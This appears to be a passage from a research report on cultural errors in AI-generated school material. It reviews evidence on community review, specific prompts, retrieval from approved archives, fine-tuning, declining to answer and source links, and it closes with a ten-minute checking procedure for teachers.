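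Qadri and colleagues question whether most cultural judgements have a single right answer for reviewers to agree on. They accept that some do, since Sri Lanka has only one Lotus Tower and a picture of it is either right or wrong. But the Pakistani participants argued about whether pictures of their cities should include tangled electricity poles and stray cats. One said that officials and ambassadors would want the pictures "whitewashed", but that he and others would keep the cats. The participants agreed on what the streets look like but differed on what a picture of Pakistan is for. In an agreement score, this difference would count as noise, so the researchers analysed the discussion instead.

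Zhao and colleagues also reported no agreement score, in their case because they wanted to find patterns in the workshop transcripts rather than count how often each occurred. Three of them had sorted the transcripts into themes, so their reason applies to the researchers' own analysis, not to ratings of culture.

Without an agreement score, a minority view is less likely to disappear into an average, and organisers have no incentive to choose a uniform panel. However, readers lose a way to tell whether another panel would have reached similar conclusions. They have to trust the researcher's choice of quotations, and a reviewer who clicked at random might go unnoticed. It seems best to calculate agreement for points with a checkable answer, such as who wears an ornament or which event comes first. For questions of taste or emphasis, the full range of answers and the reasons for them are more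 informative than a score.

### Settling disagreements

Majority voting is quick, but it would have approved the lederhosen. The researchers who studied cultural objects left disputed points out of their checklists. Workshop participants had disagreed about 33 percent of the pictures, from 13 percent for the snake boat to 63 percent for the *pallanguzhi* board. One disputed point was whether a guide cane could have red tape on it. The workshops showed that a red band often signals that the user is both deaf and blind. A checklist without this point won't reject such a cane, but it won't help a pupil learn what the band means either. The researchers acknowledge that keeping only agreed points risks repeating the dominant view.

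Discussion can produce a better answer than either side's first one. When some Pakistani participants objected that every woman in the generated pictures wore traditional clothes, another replied that most women do. A third suggestion was to show a woman in modern dress in one of four pictures. A chapter with several illustrations can do this, but a chapter with only one has to mention the variation in the caption.

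For a single lesson, the organiser can check every passage that either reviewer marked. In the example with rare errors, that is 11 passages out of 100. If the organiser acted only on passages that both reviewers marked, ten possible errors would remain in the text.

### Pay and workload

Participants in the Hawaiʻi workshops each received a $40 gift card for an hour of their time. In the study of cultural objects, people in the United Kingdom received £75 and those in India received 500 rupees, worth less than £5. Lower prices in India probably explain only part of this gap.

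Even with fair pay, a small community has few people who can do the work. Each lead in the disability study was meant to rate 300 pictures, which takes five hours at a minute per picture, on top of choosing 400 photographs. One community didn't manage the full 300. If every publisher, museum and AI company made similar requests, the same few elders would get all of them. Some of the pictures are also unpleasant, so the researchers removed those with deformed bodies before the leads saw them. This protected the reviewers, but their ratings don't cover the worst output.

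A rough check of a model's own checklists can show where community members' time is most needed. GPT-4o's checklist for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, mostly matched what the Kerala group had said, but it allowed silk where they insisted on cotton. Its checklist for a braille notetaker required a screen, which is no use to a blind person. Community members could look over such drafts in a few minutes and save longer sessions for the objects the model got wrong. Researchers would still need to ask them what they prefer. For example, notetakers can have an ordinary or a braille keyboard, and the blind participants consistently wanted pictures to show the braille one.

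### Acting on a review before it dates

A review should lead to a decision on whether to correct each fault, replace the picture, explain the disagreement in the text or drop the item. Reviewers also need to hear what was done, especially if they were promised better material and not just a research paper. A publisher can do both within weeks. Researchers who evaluate a commercial model usually have no power to change it, and should tell participants so before they start.

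Ratings of a model's output go out of date when the developer changes the model, which may happen during the study. The researchers who used Gemini suspected that a new feature for storing recent results had made their later pictures more alike. What people say about the tradition itself stays useful for longer. The participants who discussed the South Indian drum called the *mridangam* saw pictures from only two models, but researchers could apply the resulting checklist to three others. It showed that GPT-Image-1's main error was adding decorative patterns to the drum's body, whereas most pictures from the other models lacked the black circle on the drumhead.

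Researchers similarly used the disability organisations' ratings to train an automatic scorer for each community. The scorers' results matched the lead's ratings of new pictures significantly better than CLIPScore did, but the scorer was unreliable for the community that had supplied fewer than 300 ratings. The scorers may also miss kinds of mistake that the three image generators in the study never made.

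A checklist should be dated and reviewed after some years, because traditions change. An Indian participant in the South Asian workshops objected to a picture in which Punjabi women covered their heads. She said her mother and grandmother had done so, but she no longer saw women in the villages doing it.

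## Ways to reduce the errors and the evidence for each

People who know a tradition can review only a small part of the material schools generate, so it helps if that material has fewer errors before it reaches them. Some methods change the prompt or the model, and others deal with errors that remain in the finished text.

### More specific prompts

A teacher who wants a puzzle like the one about pineapples might type:

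> Write a maths word problem for fifth graders in Honolulu.

A more detailed request for the same lesson could be:

> Write a maths word problem for fifth graders in Honolulu. Three cousins, Malia, Leilani and Kai, are harvesting *kalo* in their grandmother's flooded field for a family meal this Saturday. Use whole numbers and show the working. Don't add other details about Hawaiian life. If you need one, ask me.

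The second request leaves fewer gaps for the model to fill with whatever is likely. "This Saturday" sets the scene in the present, and the working would reveal a total that gives Kai a number of items that isn't whole, such as 4.8. But to write it, a teacher has to know that people grow *kalo* in flooded fields, and one who has just moved to the islands may not.

The best evidence that specific prompts help comes from the tests of social advice described earlier, where naming the country removed most of the advantage that English-speaking countries had. For pictures, Nayak and colleagues raised an automatic score by adding missing details to the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country. Luck probably explains little of the rise, since Flux usually repeated the same fault when it drew a picture again. It could explain some, because a prompt that scores badly once tends to score a little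 better the next time.

*Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025) reports that, in informal trials, detailed prompts written by GPT-4 sometimes introduced false details, while plain ones such as "An image of plov from Azerbaijani cuisine, realistic" tended to give more accurate pictures. Added detail helps only if it is correct, and a chatbot that a teacher uses to improve a prompt may have the same gaps as the image generator.

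Sometimes no wording of a prompt will fix the error. Xiao and colleagues argue that a prompt can only move an answer within the range that a model's training and product rules allow. The model may adopt the teacher's framing without having the knowledge to act on it, which makes a bad answer sound more local. Teachers can't easily tell when they have reached that limit. Some teachers who met with Zhao and colleagues wondered whether their prompts were to blame for stereotyped output. Repeated attempts do sometimes help, and one group got a contemporary picture of *hukilau* fishing after several tries.

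### Planning tools that ask first

A lesson-planning tool can prompt hurried teachers for details they would otherwise leave out. *Glocalizing Generative AI in Education for the Global South* (2025) describes an assistant for trainee teachers in Ghana that uses "semi-autoprompts" (guiding questions, menus and half-completed sentences). It directs anyone who needs a lesson plan to a separate planner, which prompts them for the local language, practices and examples before generating the plan.

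In *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education* (Nyaaba, Nabang and colleagues, 2025), four Ghanaian specialists tested that planner, a customised version of ChatGPT. Each had more than five years' experience in their field, had worked in teacher education and knew local languages and classrooms. Each chose a standard plan that followed the national curriculum, then used the planner to produce a matching one. They scored the generated plans on 25 points in five areas and compared the two versions in writing.

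| Area | Computing | Science | Creative arts | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher agency | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.60 |
| Contextual relevance | 3.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.40 |
| Bias awareness | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.05 |
| Linguistic responsiveness | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.05 |
| Cultural representation | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.25 |

In their written comparisons, the specialists mostly preferred the generated plans. The standard computing lesson explained information security in general terms and in English. The generated one used mobile-money PINs, school reports and hospital records, and had pupils discuss them in a mixture of English and Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. The generated art lesson used Dagaare weaving and engraved calabashes, and one specialist pointed out that such materials are cheap and easy to find. The standard plans covered national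 priorities such as inclusion and digital literacy better.

However, one specialist wrote that "most of the translations are not accurate", and another that the chosen local language would exclude pupils who don't speak it. The specialists also found that the plans could contain stereotypes, which teachers would have to remove. Maths scored 1 for accurate and respectful portrayal and 0 for challenging the idea of a single culture.

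The specialists scored only the generated plans, so these scores can't show that the planner improves on the standard plans. They had also written the prompts and knew which plan was which. Each subject has a single set of scores, so the gap between art and maths may partly reflect one strict reviewer. Nyaaba and colleagues describe the scale as 0 to 3, but the scores include both 0 and 4. If the maximum was 4, cultural representation scored a little over half of it.

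Teacher agency, which measures whether a teacher can adapt and redesign the plan, has the highest average, but a plan full of mistakes could score well on it. Accurate and respectful portrayal, the criterion most relevant to this report, averaged 2.25.

In an earlier test by Nyaaba and Zhai, the planner did better than an ordinary chatbot on cultural relevance, factual accuracy and fit with the curriculum, but the test covered only one science lesson in one region. Such tools typically fail by adding local details to every part of a lesson without getting them right. A teacher who doesn't speak Dagbani can't tell whether a Dagbani sentence is correct.

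### Retrieval from approved archives

A retrieval system turns the request into a search and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The passages can come from the whole web or from a collection that a community has approved.

Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) compared giving models a collection of cultural information with letting them search the web in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, a study carried out largely at Google. They built the collection from four cultural datasets and tested it with three small models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and OLMo 2 7B. They tested web search only with Gemini. On English multiple-choice questions about daily life in Ethiopia, Gemini scored 60.3 percent without either aid, 62.9 percent with the best use of the collection and 74.2 percent with web search. When asked for the country's most popular sports team, Gemini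 chose Real Madrid without either aid and "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee club, with web search.

A simple model shows why the web helped more. Let *b* be the model's accuracy alone, *u* its accuracy when the search finds the answer, and *c* the share of questions for which that happens. If irrelevant passages do no harm,

accuracy = *c* × *u* + (1 − *c*) × *b*.

With *b* = 0.603 and an assumed *u* of 0.95, the web's score of 0.742 implies that it supplied the answer to about 40% of the questions (*c* ≈ 0.40), while the special collection's score of 0.629 implies about 7% (*c* ≈ 0.07). About a fifth to a quarter of the entries in two of the special collection's datasets concerned the United States. On a test of social norms, the collection also often returned text about the right country but the wrong situation, which could lead the models to a wrong answer.

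A collection that covers the subject well can prevent many errors. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) tests a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things, such as a dish and the festival where people eat it. The graph cut a model's errors on multiple-choice questions about Latin America by 72 percent. The reduction was 78 percent when the researchers built the graph with the test in mind, but people building an archive for pupils can't know the questions in advance.

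The improvement in quiz answers did not clearly carry over to stories. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had Gemini write stories set in ten countries by itself, with the collection, and with web search. Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the three methods. The test was a little unfair to web search, because Gemini sometimes summarised what it found instead of telling a story, and the raters marked this down. With retrieval, a story about a shared meal in Mexico named more dishes and games, but as with the Indian stories, more local vocabulary doesn't guarantee a convincing account.

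Retrieval can also introduce stereotypes. Another test described a person only as, for example, "a fighter" and asked for their nationality. The right response was to admit uncertainty, but Gemini chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with web search than without it. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) deliberately added stereotyped documents to the collection. On questions that gave too little information to answer, GPT-3.5-turbo's bias score for nationality rose from 17.8 to 24.1, although the documents did not cover nationality. Both results come from old or small models.

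A community archive should keep out most such documents. In Hawaiʻi, Kumu Connect helps teachers in Hawaiian-language schools plan computer science lessons. It appears to be the system that Zhao and colleagues credit to Rachel Baker-Ramos and her co-workers. In *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (2025), nearly 75 percent of the educators surveyed called it very or extremely important to include Hawaiian values and knowledge in computer science.

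Ka Moamoa Lab's *Education* describes a tool in which the teacher first sets the age group, computing standard and language. The tool then offers stories, proverbs and cultural practices, and explains how each relates to the computing idea. The teacher can ask for an outdoor or low-tech lesson, and edits the plan before using it. Ulu Lahui Foundation's *Kumu Connect* describes combining models such as Gemini and GPT-4 with a community-curated dataset.

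*Kumu Connect*, the published research on the tool, followed a year of design work with 13 educators and drew on observation, the educators' reflections and usability tests. These methods can show that teachers want the tool and can use it, but they don't measure how many errors its lessons contain. A story the community has approved can still end up in a bad lesson. For example, the tool might use Māui's capture of the sun to illustrate a program loop, a comparison nobody has approved, and lose what the story teaches.

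### Fine-tuning on local material

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. For text, the software shows it an example, measures how unlikely the model found each next token, and adjusts its internal numbers to make those tokens likelier. A common shortcut leaves the original numbers alone and trains a small addition. If one layer of the model is a grid of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, the addition can consist of two thin grids, 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096:

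2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, which is about 0.4 percent of 16,777,216.

This means a university or a large museum can do the computing, but finding enough good examples is harder. An image generator trained on the 152 pictures of Huayao cross-stitch learned the style of the patterns much better than their symbols.

*Where Culture Fades* (2025) shows that small changes inside an image generator can be enough to reduce errors. The researchers found a layer that responds differently to a noun alone and to the same noun with a cultural label. Adjusting the relevant units in that layer made pictures more faithful to the culture, according to both human viewers and an automatic test covering 15 regions. CLIPScore barely changed, which fits the earlier evidence that it can't detect this kind of faithfulness. But the method can only strengthen what a model has already learned, so it would not teach a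 generator a motif missing from its training pictures.

Nyaaba and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on Indigenous and community texts for lessons in Ghanaian languages, but they propose this as future research and did not test it. Using such texts also requires the community's consent, which is hard to withdraw after training. *Native Hawaiians developing sovereign AI data* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025) describes a project to build portable data centres from discarded computers, powered by sun and wind, so that Hawaiians control the technology they use. Keeping recordings on local machines would prevent a company from holding them, but the people who made them would still have to agree to their use.

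A fine-tuned model also copies the limits of its training examples. If most of them come from one master or one village, it may present that version as the whole tradition. Because the output sounds local, learners could find it harder to notice that other versions are missing.

### Asking, offering versions and declining

When a request doesn't specify a community, the model could reply with a question about it. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly good, because the teacher's answer would add the kind of detail that improved advice and pictures in the tests of prompts. The Ghanaian planner collects such detail through a fixed list of questions. A fixed list is more dependable because it doesn't require the model to detect that something is missing. A model that treats a north Indian wedding as the typical Indian one won't detect that a request for an Indian wedding leaves out the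 community.

Offering several versions would suit traditions that vary, but it fails when all the versions share an error. For example, all four of Flux's pictures of Chinese New Year showed the wrong food. A teacher might see four similar pictures and conclude that they are accurate.

Declining to answer prevents errors but can lead to omission. Suppose a correct detail is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points, and declining scores 0. A model that is right with probability *p* should answer only if

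*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*).

If a wrong detail does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should include a detail only when its confidence is above 75 percent. A model with 90 percent confidence in its details about a national festival and 60 percent in those about a village festival would then describe the first and leave out the second. The community with fewer texts about it is therefore the one left out. Raising the penalty for errors makes this worse because it raises the threshold.

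The way a model declines to answer matters as much as how often it does so. A reply such as "I'm not sure which dance belongs to this festival, so ask someone who takes part" gives a pupil a question to pursue, unlike the Brazilian answers stating that no information exists. A useful test would score these replies separately and report the refusal rate for each community.

### Links to sources

Sources let a teacher check an answer without relying on how confident it sounds. A link is most useful when the software retrieved the page before writing, because the model then had the passage available. A model without retrieval can produce references from memory, including some to works that don't exist. Even when the page is real, the model may misrepresent it or add something that isn't there.

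A teacher therefore has to open the page and find the sentence, which could use up much of the time that AI saves. Some participants in the Hawaiʻi workshops already felt they had to "double-check" every response.

A real source can also be unreliable. The same teachers described Hawaiian-language newspapers that claimed *ʻohana* (family) was "a made up word" or that surfing was bad. An AI could cite one of these newspapers accurately, and the newspaper would look authoritative to an outsider because it is in Hawaiian. The teachers designed a way to trace sources that could help, but nobody has built it. For now, a teacher can at least look for a named author with a connection to the community.

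### Flawed output as the lesson

Some teachers want to show pupils faulty output and have them find the mistakes, and adults have tried similar exercises. In Civics of Technology's *Questioning AI Images in Teacher Education* (November 2026), Matthew Deroo describes asking trainee teachers to generate pictures of classrooms where pupils speak several languages. The trainees recorded their prompts, questioned the pictures together and wrote about what they had learned. They noticed that the pictures had the right desks and books but did not convincingly show people using their languages with one another.

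In *Creativity and Awareness in Co-Creation of Art Using Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems*, Condorelli and Berti (2025) describe a university seminar they ran on local heritage in South Tyrol, a border region of northern Italy. They explained how image generators work before students used them, and discussed gaps in the training data. Their evidence is two student examples and group discussions. This evidence makes it plausible that the exercise prompts people to look critically at generated images, but it doesn't measure whether a child would catch the next mistake alone.

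Pupils need something to compare AI output with if they are to find its errors. ISTE, an American association for educational technology, describes Native students in New Mexico who generate pictures from descriptions of their tribes to connect with their ancestral culture. They could learn a good deal about both the tribe and the software if an elder reviews the pictures with them, but otherwise they may learn the generator's clichés. Pupils may also remember a false detail and forget that it was false.

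Researchers could test the exercise by giving pupils a new text with known errors before and after the lessons. They would also need to count the correct passages that pupils wrongly mark as errors. A pupil who marks 12 passages and finds 6 of the 8 real errors has found 75 percent of the errors, but half of the marks are wrong. If the share of errors found and the share of wrong marks both rise after the lessons, pupils may have learned to distrust everything rather than to recognise errors.

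### Developers and education authorities

Developers publish some cultural tests of their own, including the Google study of retrieval and OpenAI's IndQA. IndQA, released in November 2025, has 2,278 questions on Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages, written with 261 experts. A model grades the answers against criteria that the experts wrote, which is the more reliable way to use a model judge. But OpenAI kept questions that its strongest models at the time tended to fail, so scores can show progress between models but don't measure how often a teacher will meet an error.

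Official guidance mostly leaves the final check to schools. England's Department for Education holds whoever produces a document responsible for its content, however they wrote it. In its January 2025 safety expectations for AI products, the department also asks suppliers to test with a diverse and realistic range of users. Under Australia's national framework, which goes further on heritage, schools should respect Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property when they use generative AI. None of this guidance covers how a teacher can recognise a cultural error such as the wrong drum.

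Hawaiʻi has required schools to teach Hawaiian culture and language since 1987, and teachers told Zhao and colleagues that the state now also encourages them to use AI. These goals can conflict. A Native Hawaiian participant expected many new arrivals from the mainland to use faulty output "without thinking twice".

### A ten-minute check

The procedure below is for a teacher who has a generated draft and no specialist to consult. Nobody has tested it as a whole. The last column shows which steps have some evidence behind them and which rest on judgement.

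| Time | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Before reading, note two things the lesson should include. Ask whether the community shares this practice with outsiders. | Judgement. Reviewers in *Back to the Communities* wrote expectations first, but the study didn't measure the effect. |
| 2 minutes | Underline names, objects, places and the order of events. Choose the three that would matter most if wrong. | Evidence that such details are often wrong. The choice of three is judgement. |
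| 2 minutes | In a new chat, ask a direct question about each, such as "Who wears this, and when?" | Some evidence. Models answered about three in four English questions drawn from their own errors, but fewer in Indian languages. |
| 3 minutes | Check the same details in a source with a named author who belongs to the community or worked with it. | Judgement, though the case for it is strong. |
| 1 minute | Replace the community's name with a neighbour's. If nothing sounds wrong, the text is probably generic. Look for needless past tense and tourist symbols. | Judgement, based on faults that reviewers often report. |
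| 1 minute | Keep what you have confirmed, cut what you can't, and send one remaining question to someone who knows the practice. | Evidence that local readers notice faults others miss. The decision to cut is judgement. |

The direct questions in the third step can flag a possible error, but they can't show whether the text is right, because the second answer may repeat the first mistake. If the cuts remove the only mention of a community, the teacher should postpone that part of the lesson and find someone to ask. The teacher should also wait for that person's answer before teaching anything about a sacred object or a closed ceremony.
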